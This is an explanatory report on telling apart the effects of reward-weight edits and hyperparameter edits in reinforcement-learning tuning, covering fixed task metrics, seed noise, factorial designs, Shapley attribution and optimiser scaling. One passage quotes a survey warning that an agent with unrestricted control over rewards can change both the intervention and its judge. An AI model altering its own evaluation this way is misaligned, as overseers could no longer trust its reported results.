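# Telling reward effects from hyperparameter effects when both change in the same training iteration

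## Reward weights, hyperparameters and the score used to compare runs

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical signal. Engineers use RL to train robots to walk, game characters to drive and language models to solve mathematics problems. The first attempt seldom produces the behaviour they want, so they work in iterations, each time editing the configuration, training the agent, scoring the result and deciding what to keep. The configuration includes reward weights, which set how much each term counts in the reward, and hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which set how the training algorithm learns from that reward. If an iteration changes both, which this report calls a double edit, a change in score could come from the reward weights, the hyperparameters or both.

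Separating the effects of reward weights from those of hyperparameters requires some knowledge of how each affects training. It also requires a score that is calculated the same way before and after the change, so the reward itself is unsuitable when its weights change.

### Inside one training run

At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions; in most current systems it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

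$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so training favours the quicker route. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The reward is usually a sum of several terms. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, trained a simulated car to lap a racetrack with a reward of the form

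$$r_t = \sum_k w_k f_k(s_t, a_t)$$

Each function f measures one aspect of the driving in state s under action a: speed, leaving the road, or keeping to a line along the track. Each w is the reward weight on that aspect. Tuning this reward changes only the weights. A large weight on speed with a small off-road penalty gives a fast car that crashes, and the reverse can give a car that hardly moves.

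Hyperparameters enter training at a different point from reward weights. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, the current policy first collects a batch of experience. The algorithm then estimates how much better each action turned out than the policy's average from that state, and shifts the network's parameters to make the better actions more likely. The learning rate scales each shift. A rate that is too large can ruin a working policy, while one that is too small wastes the training budget.

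The clipping range also discourages large policy changes. PPO computes the ratio of an action's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the old one, and removes any incentive to push that ratio beyond 1 ± ε. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives 0.2 as the typical ε. At that value, if an action with probability 0.10 turns out well, the objective provides no incentive to raise its probability above 0.12 in that round.

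Two more coefficients add terms to the quantity that training optimises. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions, and the entropy coefficient sets the size of a bonus for spreading it. This bonus keeps the agent exploring because it favours policies that succeed while acting as randomly as possible, according to *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024). The KL coefficient, common in the training of language models, sets the size of a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model. These settings interact. For example, *LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes raising the learning rate to get a stalled run moving while raising the KL penalty so that the larger steps do not make the run diverge.

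### The outer loop and who runs it

Everything so far happens within one run, but an outer loop changes the reward weights between runs. The racing study is a clear example because Afonso and colleagues ran the same loop twice, once with a human expert and once with a language model, OpenAI's o3. In each iteration, the expert or the model received the earlier weights and a summary of the resulting driving, and returned new weights. A new agent then trained to convergence on those weights. Neither the expert nor the model received any video.

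The car trained with the language model's first attempt completed 12.4% of its laps. The completion rate rose to 73.6% after one round of feedback and 80.4% after five. The expert's car started at 0% and reached 93.6% by the fourth round, then fell to 26.0% after another edit.

Engineers still run this loop by hand, but since 2025 language-model agents have taken over more of it, including the choice of hyperparameters. In Wei, Shan and colleagues' *Agent²* (2025), a language model reads summaries of the training logs, rewrites the reward function and the hyperparameters in separate stages, and keeps the best-scoring version. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), Anthropic's Claude did similar work on a four-legged robot, under a human supervisor.

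Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRL*, let agents edit a run while it was still training. Some of the agents watch gradients, rewards, sample outputs and test scores; others propose changes and criticise each other's proposals; one decides what to apply. In a run that trained a language model on mathematics, the agents repaired the grader, the program that marks answers and so determines the reward, at steps 3, 6, 10 and 38. They also introduced a KL penalty with coefficient 0.001 at step 22 and raised it to 0.01 at step 27. Accuracy rose from 65.53% to 73.16% by step 64, while a comparison run with the original recipe fell to 56.05%. The 17-point gap is evidence that the edits helped as a package, but it is weak evidence because there was only one run on each side. The two accuracy curves also don't show how much of the gap came from the grader repairs and how much from the KL penalty.

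### Why the training reward cannot rank configurations

Tang and colleagues could at least measure that gap, because they kept the evaluation fixed while the reward changed. The reward is the easiest number to find in a training log, but it is unsuitable for measuring it.

Suppose the racing car's speed term adds up to 100 over one episode and its off-road term adds up to 10. With weights of 1 on speed and −5 on leaving the road, the total reward is 100 − 50 = 50. If the speed weight is doubled and the car drives the same lap in the same way, the total is 200 − 50 = 150, so the reported reward triples with no change in the driving.

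The comparison can even favor the worse car. A more reckless car, with 105 for speed and 20 for leaving the road, would score 210 − 100 = 110 under the new weights but only 5 under the original ones. The careful car scored 50 under the original weights, so an engineer who compared 50 with 110 would keep the reckless car.

Some hyperparameters distort the log in the same way. If the log reports discounted return, raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the score even when the agent behaves identically, because a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps then counts as 0.86 instead of 0.46. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues therefore recommend, in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, scoring the undiscounted return when the discount is a setting of the agent rather than part of the task.

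The remedy is a task metric, a measure of success whose definition stays the same when the reward changes. The racing study used the share of laps completed, the share of attempts in which the car left the road, and the number of steps per lap. In *RF-Agent* (2026), a language model writes reward functions and receives feedback that lists a separate task score next to the reward terms. When the model being trained is a language model, the usual task metric is accuracy on held-out problems.

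Rescaling the rewards is a poor substitute for scoring all runs on a common measure. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) compared several reward systems with different native scales, and reported a version of each reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its own system. This preserves the order of runs that share a reward, but the best run under every reward scores exactly 1, however well or badly it performs. The study therefore also reported a common accuracy measure for comparisons across rewards.

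Some projects have no metric that their engineers trust, because qualities such as "walks naturally" and "writes helpfully" are hard to measure. Engineers can still compare two hyperparameter settings under one fixed reward, using undiscounted return without the entropy and KL terms, although this only shows which setting is better at earning that reward. A reward edit removes that common scale, so "the effect of the edit" has no definite meaning until somebody supplies another. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, warns that an agent with unrestricted control over rewards can change "both the intervention and its judge".

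A language model can draft the missing metric. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) compared LEARN-Opt, a system that generates its own evaluation measures, with a variant whose measures were fixed in advance, and found similar peak performance. That is encouraging for finding a good policy, but attribution also requires keeping the metric unchanged across all runs, whoever wrote it, and even an unchanged metric can measure the wrong thing.

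### Seed noise

A fixed task metric removes one source of false improvement, but random variation between runs remains. Random numbers determine the network's starting parameters, the agent's exploratory actions and often the environment's behaviour. The seed is the number that starts the random sequence. Two runs with the same configuration and different seeds see different data from early on and can end up with quite different policies. Patterson and colleagues treat a single run as one draw from a distribution of performance. Seed noise is the spread of that distribution. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of language-model evaluation, estimates it as the standard deviation of final scores over several runs of one configuration.

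A configuration might average a 60% success rate over many seeds, with a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds. One run could then score 57% and another, with a different seed, 64%. If someone had made an edit between the two runs, the edit would have got credit for the 7-point gain. If scores are normally distributed, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points, so a gain of 7 points or more occurs by chance about 16% of the time. Averaging over n seeds on each side reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 5 × √(2/n). With five seeds per side, a gain that large occurs by chance in slightly more than 1% of comparisons.

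Keeping the best result makes the problem worse. The best of five runs of this unchanged configuration will score, on average, nearly 6 points above the configuration's true mean, and a loop that keeps the top score will record that run as progress.

Real spreads are often this size. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) measured language models trained by coding agents, with three training seeds each, and found standard deviations mostly between one and three points, with one of 6.9. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared reward objectives and found that scores varied more between runs than between objectives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one configuration ten times on a simulated running robot, split the runs into two groups of five, and found that the groups' average learning curves differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016).

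How many seeds are enough depends on the shape of the distribution, which nobody knows beforehand. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs insufficient for strong claims in almost all cases. In one of their examples about 5% of runs fail badly, and ten runs have a 60% chance of containing no failure at all, so the average looks too high and the spread too small. An edit can also change the spread and leave the mean alone. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), a study outside RL, two settings of one hyperparameter averaged 21.2 and 20.8 points over three seeds, with standard deviations of 7.9 and 2.1. The noisier setting had scored 30.3, 16.2 and 17.1. Anyone who had stopped after the 30.3 would have reported a large improvement. (Three seeds are few for estimating a spread, so the contrast between 7.9 and 2.1 is itself rough.)

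Extra test episodes do not help with any of this. Afonso and colleagues scored every trained car on 250 episodes, in five batches with different seeds, but they trained only one car for each set of weights. Their error bars therefore cover only the measurement of that car and not the variation between cars trained with the same weights. The differences between the language model's results in successive rounds (73.6%, 62.0% and 72.4%) could easily be noise from the training seed. The expert's fall from 93.6% to 26.0% probably is not seed noise, but one run per configuration cannot rule that out.

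### Notation for the four configurations

Comparisons between configurations therefore need a fixed task metric averaged over training seeds. Y denotes this average, with two digits marking the configuration, the first for the reward weights and the second for the hyperparameters. A 0 means the old setting and a 1 means the new one.

| | Old hyperparameters | New hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward weights | Y00 | Y01 |
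| New reward weights | Y10 | Y11 |

Y00 is the average score with nothing changed, Y10 with only the new reward, Y01 with only the new hyperparameters, and Y11 with both. If each average is over n runs and scores have a standard deviation of σ across seeds, each Y has a standard error of σ/√n. An engineer who changes both at once measures Y00 and Y11 but not Y10 or Y01.

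## Why a double edit leaves the cause unidentified

Suppose a robot completes its task in 60% of attempts. An engineer changes the reward weights and the learning rate in the same iteration and retrains the robot, which then succeeds in 75% of attempts. Each figure is an average over enough seeds to make seed noise negligible, so Y00 = 60 and Y11 = 75. The engineer cannot tell from these two averages how much of the 15-point gain came from the reward edit, and more runs of the same two configurations would not help.

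### One difference, three unknowns

Made alone, the reward edit would change the score by Y10 − Y00, and the hyperparameter edit would change it by Y01 − Y00. The two changes need not add up to 15, because one edit may help or hinder the other. The interaction makes up the difference:

$$Y_{11}-Y_{00} = \underbrace{(Y_{10}-Y_{00})}_{\text{reward edit alone}} + \underbrace{(Y_{01}-Y_{00})}_{\text{hyperparameter edit alone}} + \underbrace{(Y_{11}-Y_{10}-Y_{01}+Y_{00})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

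This equation holds for any four numbers because the extra terms on the right cancel, so it requires no assumptions about reinforcement learning. The engineer knows that the left side is 15, but every bracket on the right contains Y10 or Y01, the scores of configurations that nobody trained. The three bracketed terms are therefore unknown, and infinitely many combinations of values satisfy the equation. The table shows three such combinations.

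| | Y00 | Y10 | Y01 | Y11 | Reward edit alone | Hyperparameter edit alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 60 | 75 | 60 | 75 | +15 | 0 | 0 |
| World B | 60 | 60 | 75 | 75 | 0 | +15 | 0 |
| World C | 60 | 55 | 58 | 75 | −5 | −2 | +22 |

The engineer sees 60 and then 75 in all three worlds. In World A the reward edit causes the whole improvement, and in World B the hyperparameter edit does. In World C each edit alone makes the robot slightly worse, and only the two together help. That could happen if the new reward requires finer movements, which the robot can't learn at the old, higher learning rate, while the new rate only slows training under the old reward.

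Jeunen, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Causal Effects from Sets of Interventions*, studied the general problem, which also arises when patients take several medicines at once or several advertising campaigns reach the same person. They define a quantity as identifiable if infinitely many samples would be enough to determine it. A quantity is not identifiable if two models produce the same data but give it different values. Worlds A and B are such a pair, because Y00 and Y11 are the same in both, but the reward edit adds 15 points in one and nothing in the other.

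Running more seeds therefore doesn't help identify the cause. With a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, going from five runs of each configuration to 500 cuts the standard error of the gain from about 3.2 points to about 0.3. The engineer then has a more precise estimate of the gain, but the gain is 15 points in all three worlds.

Assuming that the interaction is zero doesn't help much either. This rules out World C, but the separate effects of the two edits are still unknown, and any pair that adds up to 15 fits the result. The reward edit's effect could be 15 with a hyperparameter effect of 0, 0 with a hyperparameter effect of 15, or 40 with a hyperparameter effect of -25.

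Jeunen and colleagues found conditions under which data on joint interventions reveal the separate effects. For example, the effects can be separated if the treatments do not cause one another and the noise is Gaussian, additive, and independent of the recorded background variables. But their method also uses observational data, in which the treatments vary without anyone setting them, and it has to learn the outcome as a function of all the treatments, which takes data at many combinations of values. A double edit provides only two combinations. Hidden factors that influence both treatment and outcome are a large part of the medical problem, but an engineer sets the reward and the hyperparameters directly and lacks only the scores for the other two combinations.

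### Simple effects, main effects and interaction

Even with all four scores, "the effect of the reward edit" could refer to several different numbers. A simple effect is the change in score from one edit while the other side stays at a stated setting. The reward edit has two:

$$\text{under the old hyperparameters: } Y_{10}-Y_{00} \qquad \text{under the new hyperparameters: } Y_{11}-Y_{01}$$

In World C these are 55 − 60 = −5 and 75 − 58 = +17. The hyperparameter edit also has two simple effects, Y01 − Y00 = −2 under the old reward and Y11 − Y10 = +20 under the new one. Statisticians often call these conditional effects, as in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021), which defines the interaction as the difference between two of them:

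$$I = (Y_{11}-Y_{01})-(Y_{10}-Y_{00}) = Y_{11}-Y_{10}-Y_{01}+Y_{00}$$

For World C, the interaction is 17 − (−5) = 22. Starting from the hyperparameter edit also gives 20 − (−2) = 22, so the interaction can't be attributed to either edit alone.

The main effect of an edit is the average of its simple effects:

$$M_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{10}-Y_{00})+(Y_{11}-Y_{01})\right] \qquad M_H = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{01}-Y_{00})+(Y_{11}-Y_{10})\right]$$

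World C has main effects of 6 for the reward edit and 9 for the hyperparameter edit.

Textbooks and software scale the interaction differently. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, define every effect as the average of one half of the outcomes minus the average of the other half, so their interaction is half of I, or 11 in World C. Anyone comparing interactions from two studies should check which convention each study used.

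Whether the two edits interact can also depend on the scale of the task metric. A different robot might score 20 at the start, 40 with the new reward, 30 with the new hyperparameters and 60 with both. In points, the interaction is 60 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 10. In ratios there is none, because the reward edit doubles the score under either set of hyperparameters. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for medical research, describes the same choice between additive and multiplicative models and warns that neither points to a particular biological mechanism. In training, too, an interaction in points may reflect only the choice of units. In World C, however, the reward edit lowers the score under the old hyperparameters and raises it under the new ones, and no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can remove that reversal.

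### Dividing the 15 points

People who ask how much of the gain came from the reward usually expect two shares that add up to the total. Making the edits one at a time and crediting each with the change it brings produces such shares, but they depend on the order of the edits. In World C, if the engineer edits the reward first, the score falls from 60 to 55 and then rises to 75, so the reward's share is −5 and the hyperparameters' share is +20. If the engineer edits the hyperparameters first, the score falls from 60 to 58 and then rises to 75, so the hyperparameters' share is −2 and the reward's share is +17. Both pairs add up to the 15-point gain, but they differ because the second edit is credited with the whole interaction.

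The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages each edit's effect over the possible orders of making the edits. With two edits there are two orders, so the reward's share is (−5 + 17)/2 = 6 and the hyperparameters' share is (−2 + 20)/2 = 9. Each share equals the edit's effect when made alone plus half of the interaction. With two edits the shares equal the main effects, but with three or more, Shapley values and main effects weight the configurations differently.

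Three axioms support this choice. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists them for rules that divide up the whole total: participants who always contribute equally get equal shares, a participant who never contributes gets nothing, and if two games are added together, each participant's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three. Kumar and colleagues question the last axiom, additivity, because adding two games often has no clear meaning. That objection is weaker here because a task metric is often an average over several tasks, and it seems reasonable that an edit's share of the average should be the average of its shares.

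Other parts of their criticism carry over better, although it was about the inputs of predictive models, not training edits. One is that the shares depend on how the participants are counted. Suppose the hyperparameter edit in World C consisted of two changes, to the learning rate and the clipping range, and that either change alone would have had the full effect of both. There are now three edits and six possible orders. The reward edit contributes −5 in the two orders where it comes first and +17 in the other four. Its share rises from 6 to about 9.7, leaving 5.3 for the two hyperparameter changes together. The reward now appears to matter more than the hyperparameters, although every configuration scores the same as before.

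Kumar and colleagues also object that a Shapley value does not correspond to any particular action, because it averages several contributions and changing one input produces only one of them. In World C, adding the reward edit to the original configuration lowers the score by 5 points, and removing it from the final configuration lowers the score by 17. Neither action changes the score by 6 points, the reward edit's Shapley value. A colleague who read "+6 from the reward" and copied the new reward into a project that still used the old hyperparameters would see the score fall instead of rise.

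Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article on genetics, rejects any division of credit between causes that interact. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick is not a useful measure of their contributions. According to *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), it is widely accepted that, in a single case, a trait that depends on both genes and environment cannot be credited to either in particular.

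The question "which edit caused the gain?" combines two problems that Lewontin separates. The first is to determine which of several alternative causes is the true one, as when the engineer asks whether World A or World B is true. Training the missing configurations answers that. The second is to divide a result between causes that worked jointly, as in World C, and no amount of data gives a unique answer to it. Lewontin would presumably regard 6 and 9 as correctly calculated answers to a badly posed question.

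His criticism of averages is also relevant to main effects. An average effect depends on which settings it includes and how they are weighted. The main effect of 6 gives equal weight to the old and new hyperparameters. If nine out of ten future projects will keep the old ones, the average effect of the reward edit across those ten projects is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 17 = −2.8, which has the opposite sign.

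The Shapley split is still useful when the interaction is zero or small. If it is zero, both orders of applying the edits give the same shares, and each share equals that edit's effect. If it is small compared with the separate effects, the shares are close to what either order would give and can serve as a rough ranking, provided the reader is also given the interaction. In World C the interaction is larger than the entire gain, so it is better to report the four scores than any pair of shares.

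### Comparing rewards after retuning

Someone who asks whether the new reward is better may want to know how well each reward performs with hyperparameters that suit it. The old hyperparameters have often been tuned over many rounds with the old reward, so testing a new reward under them can make it look worse than it is.

*A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a chapter of Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023), sorts hyperparameters by their role in an experiment. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. Nuisance hyperparameters must be tuned separately for each scientific setting to make the comparison fair. Fixed hyperparameters stay constant, and the conclusions may not hold at other values of them. In the guide's example, someone who wants to know whether more layers improve a network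 should retune the learning rate for each number of layers, because the best rate generally depends on the architecture.

The guide is about deep learning in general, but the scheme extends naturally to rewards. The reward weights take the scientific role, and each hyperparameter is either nuisance or fixed. If h stands for a setting of the hyperparameters and Y(r, h) for the average task metric with reward r, the retuned comparison is

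$$\max_h Y(r_{\text{new}},h)-\max_h Y(r_{\text{old}},h)$$

The next table has answers to four questions about the same reward edit. For simplicity, the only candidates in the last row are the old and new hyperparameters.

| Question about the reward edit | Formula | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it add to the old configuration? | Y10 − Y00 | +15 | 0 | −5 |
| What does it add once the new hyperparameters are in place? | Y11 − Y01 | +15 | 0 | +17 |
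| What does it add on average? | M_R | +15 | 0 | +6 |
| How much better is it with the best hyperparameters for each reward? | max(Y10, Y11) − max(Y00, Y01) | +15 | 0 | +15 |

In World C, the old reward does best with the old hyperparameters (60) and the new reward does best with the new ones (75), so the new reward is 15 points better after retuning. Comparing the two hyperparameter settings in the same way, with the better reward chosen for each, also gives 15 points. These gains add up to 30, twice the actual gain, so the retuned comparison cannot divide credit between the two edits. It is the right comparison for someone choosing a reward who intends to tune afterwards.

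A double edit does not identify this quantity either, because it also differs between Worlds A and B. Even all four scores identify it only if the choice is limited to two hyperparameter settings. A third setting might score 78 with the old reward and 76 with the new one, which would make the new reward 2 points worse after retuning.

The price of a fair comparison is a search on each side. Google's guide warns that the more nuisance hyperparameters an experimenter tries to tune, the greater the risk of tuning them too little for some settings and reaching the wrong conclusion. It advises against fixing optimiser settings such as the learning rate without good reason, because they tend to interact the most with other changes. Both rewards also need the same number of trials, because keeping the best run favours the side that had more of them. With the same 5-point seed noise and no real differences,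 the best of 20 runs beats the best of five by about 3.5 points on average. (Running the two winners again on new seeds removes this kind of luck, though not the disadvantage of the reward that got the shorter search.)

### Logs of many iterations

A tuning project may leave a log of dozens of runs, and it is tempting to hope that a statistical model can extract what a single double edit could not. The usual tool is a regression. For each run i, let R_i be 1 if the run used the new reward and 0 otherwise, and let H_i do the same for the hyperparameters:

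$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_R R_i + \beta_H H_i + \beta_{RH} R_i H_i + \text{noise}$$

Here β_R and β_H are the effects of each edit made alone, and β_RH is the interaction. If the two edits always occur together, R_i, H_i and their product are equal in every run. The regression then has three identical columns of zeros and ones. Because these columns are collinear, the data determine only the sum of the three coefficients, which is 15.

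Software may still print separate numbers, but they reflect how it handles redundant columns. A program that drops redundant columns and keeps the first will assign all 15 points to the reward, or to the hyperparameters if their column came first. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, assigns about 5 points to each column.

A longer log helps separate the effects of two edits only when the same edit appears both with and without its partner. In a typical project, each iteration makes new edits on top of the old ones. Ten successive double edits then give ten differences in results, but they involve 20 edits and 190 pairs that might interact.

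A log that contains only some of the four configurations may be enough to identify some effects but not others. The following table shows which effects can be identified from which configurations.

| Configurations in the log | Identified | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Y00, Y11 | Total gain | Every separate effect |
| Y00, Y10, Y11 | Reward edit under the old hyperparameters; hyperparameter edit under the new reward | The other two simple effects, both main effects and the interaction |
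| Y00, Y01, Y11 | Hyperparameter edit under the old reward; reward edit under the new hyperparameters | The other two simple effects, both main effects and the interaction |
| Y00, Y10, Y01 | Both edits made alone | The score with both edits, and so the interaction |

Two engineers in World C could read different logs and come to opposite conclusions. One, whose log contains Y00, Y10 and Y11, would find that the reward change lowered the score by 5 points and the hyperparameter change raised it by 20. The other, whose log contains Y00, Y01 and Y11, would find that the hyperparameter change lowered the score by 2 points and the reward change raised it by 17. Both would have measured real simple effects, but they would be wrong to report the reward effect without saying whether it was measured under the old or the new hyperparameters.

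A log in the last row has the opposite gap, with the edits tried separately but never together. Adding the two effects would predict a score of 60 − 5 − 2 = 53 for the pair, so an engineer might well discard both edits, even though the true score is 75. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) uses two models with on–off variables to show that separate edits also don't, in general, reveal the joint effect. In both models the outcome needs switch 2 to be on, and switch 2 normally comes on only if switch 1 is on. In one of them the outcome also needs switch 1 directly. Setting either switch by hand while leaving the other alone gives the same results in both models. The results differ only when an experimenter holds switch 1 off and switch 2 on at the same time.

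When a log does include runs with only one of the edits, the configuration with the fewest runs limits how precisely the separate effects can be estimated. In a log of 20 runs, suppose nine have neither edit, nine have both, and one has each edit alone, with the same 5-point standard deviation between seeds. The standard error is about 2.4 points for the total gain, but about 5.3 points for the effect of the reward edit under the old hyperparameters. Another hundred runs with both edits would not reduce the larger error, because that estimate relies on the single run with the reward edit alone.

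### Training curves, prior knowledge and a higher score

Engineers usually have training curves as well as the two scores, and the curves can help explain why the score changed. Google's guide recommends examining them for at least the best few trials and looking for patterns such as validation error that rises during training or a score that swings from step to step near the end. Suppose the robot's old run kept swinging between 50% and 70% late in training and the new one settled at 75%. The guide lists a learning rate that is too high late in training as one likely cause of such swings, so an engineer who had just lowered the rate would have a plausible explanation.

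Yet curves come from the same two configurations as the final scores. Each point on a curve is another outcome with the same two values missing, so the engineer can't see whether the swings would have stopped with only the new learning rate. The guide lists other causes of swings, including small validation sets and random variation between batches, and a gentler reward might also have steadied training. To infer a cause from the pattern, the engineer has to assume which edits can produce it. Some of these assumptions are very safe, and with them a curve can rule out an explanation that the final scores allow. Curves also help more when the edits take effect at different times within a run, as in the *AutoRL* run described earlier, where a KL penalty was added at step 22, after three of the four grader repairs. Even there, a change in the curve after step 22 may be a delayed result of an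 earlier repair.

Prior knowledge is a better way to separate the two effects, because identification always depends on assumptions. If the hyperparameter edit changed only how often the program writes to its log, the engineer can set its effect and the interaction to zero and attribute all 15 points to the reward edit. An earlier experiment that measured Y01 on the same robot and software would also supply one of the missing scores. Weaker knowledge can still bound the reward edit's effect. Because a success rate must lie between 0 and 100, the reward edit under the old hyperparameters changes the score by between −60 and +40 points. If the engineer is also confident that neither edit does harm alone and that the interaction is zero, the range narrows to 0 to 15.

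Such conclusions come from the assumptions, though, and the double edit adds little evidence for them. Suppose the engineer initially considers World A twice as likely as World B. Both worlds would produce a rise from 60 to 75, so after seeing that rise the engineer should still consider A twice as likely. The result is evidence only against worlds that would produce a different result, such as one in which neither edit has any effect.

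The most doubtful assumption is that interactions are negligible. Designers of experiments often start from it because, in many systems, the separate effects of factors are much larger than their interactions. It is least safe near a well-tuned configuration. Tuning has already made the easy improvements there, so a small change to any one setting has almost no effect or a slightly harmful one, and further improvement may require changing two settings together. In RL specifically, *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) reports complex dependencies between the hyperparameters and the reward in a simulated lunar lander.

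If the score rose, an engineer deciding only whether to replace the old configuration with the new one doesn't need to know why. That decision depends on Y11 − Y00, which the double edit does identify. Google's guide likewise recommends adopting a change that beats the baseline after accounting for variation between runs, even without complete certainty, as long as the improvement outweighs any added complexity.

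A rise in score does not show that both edits should stay. If the reward edit alone had raised the robot's score from 60 to 85 and the hyperparameter edit had then lowered it to 75, the engineer would have seen the same 15-point gain and kept a hyperparameter change that lowers the score by 10 points. The guide warns about changes that survive in good configurations through "historical accident", and double edits make them easy to pick up. The cause also matters when someone wants to simplify the configuration, move the reward to another robot or decide what to edit next. Whether finding the cause is worth the extra training runs depends on their cost.

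## When a reward edit and a hyperparameter edit are the same change

Before running more experiments, an engineer should check whether the two edits have different effects on training. Under the simplest training algorithm, doubling every reward weight produces exactly the same run as doubling the learning rate. If the engineer makes both edits and the score rises, the gain can't be attributed to one rather than the other, even with scores from runs with neither edit, each edit alone, and both. A small change to the algorithm can make two edits equivalent or make them differ.

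### Reward scale and learning rate

The simplest policy-gradient algorithm plays an episode, adds up its return G and changes the policy's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

Here α is the learning rate, and the gradient points in the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely. If an engineer multiplies every reward by a positive number c, the return becomes cG and the update becomes

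$$\alpha\,(cG)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = (c\alpha)\,G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

The right-hand side is the update for the original reward at a learning rate of cα. With the same seed, the two runs therefore take the same first step, then collect the same experience and stay identical to the end. This equivalence requires ordinary gradient ascent, no other terms in the objective and the same factor c on every part of the reward. Raising only the weight on speed in the racing car's reward changes which laps earn the most, which a change in learning rate cannot do.

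Suppose the engineer doubles the reward scale and halves the learning rate. Only the product of the two affects training, so training proceeds exactly as before. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Configuration | Reward scale | Learning rate | Product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y00 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 60 |
| Y10 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 45 |
| Y01 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 52 |
| Y11 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 60 |

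Doubling the reward alone lowers the score from 60 to 45 because the steps become too large. Halving the learning rate alone lowers it to 52 because training ends too soon. Making both changes leaves the score at 60, so the interaction is 60 − 45 − 52 + 60 = 23 points. This interaction only describes how the score varies with the product of the reward scale and the learning rate, so it is not evidence of a deep connection between the reward and the optimiser.

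If the engineer had doubled both settings instead, the product would have risen to 0.04, the same as quadrupling either one alone. Training the missing configurations would show which edit was responsible in Worlds A and B, but not here, because Y10 and Y01 are the same run.

### Adam, critics and clipping

Most deep RL systems replace the plain update with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares, and takes the step

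$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\delta}$$

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the reward by c multiplies both m and √v by c, so the factor cancels except for δ. With δ = 10⁻⁸ and gradients around 10⁻³, doubling the reward changes the step by about five parts in a million. (If the gradients are themselves around 10⁻⁸, the step grows by a third.) Halving α still halves every step, so the two edits no longer match: the reward edit does almost nothing and the learning-rate edit does what it always did.

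In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction for agents that learn value estimates. They note that in a simple agent with plain gradient descent, a scaling factor has the same effect in many of the places a programmer could insert it, but adaptive optimisers and gradient clipping can make the effects differ.

The cancellation under Adam also assumes that the whole gradient scales with the reward. An entropy bonus does not. If g_R is the gradient of the reward, g_H the gradient of the entropy and τ the entropy coefficient, scaling the reward gives

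$$c\,g_R+\tau\,g_H = c\left(g_R+\frac{\tau}{c}\,g_H\right)$$

Under plain gradient ascent, multiplying the reward by c is the same as multiplying the learning rate by c and dividing the entropy coefficient by c. Adam cancels the change in learning rate but not the change in the entropy coefficient, so scaling up the reward still reduces exploration. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) likewise concludes that the ratio of the entropy coefficient to the reward scale determines how much the agent explores.

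A critic also breaks the match. Many algorithms use this network, which estimates the value of each state, to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Ignoring discounting, suppose an action earns a reward of 0.2 and takes the agent from a state the new critic values at 0.5 to one it values at 0.6. The estimated advantage is 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.3. Doubling the reward raises it to 0.5 instead of 0.6, because the critic's initial estimates have not doubled. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that multiplying rewards by a suitable constant more than doubled PPO's average reward on three simulated walking tasks, and suggests this mismatch as a possible reason. If the critic shares a network with the policy and the algorithm normalises the advantages, a larger reward also increases the gradient from the value loss while leaving the policy's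 part of the gradient unchanged.

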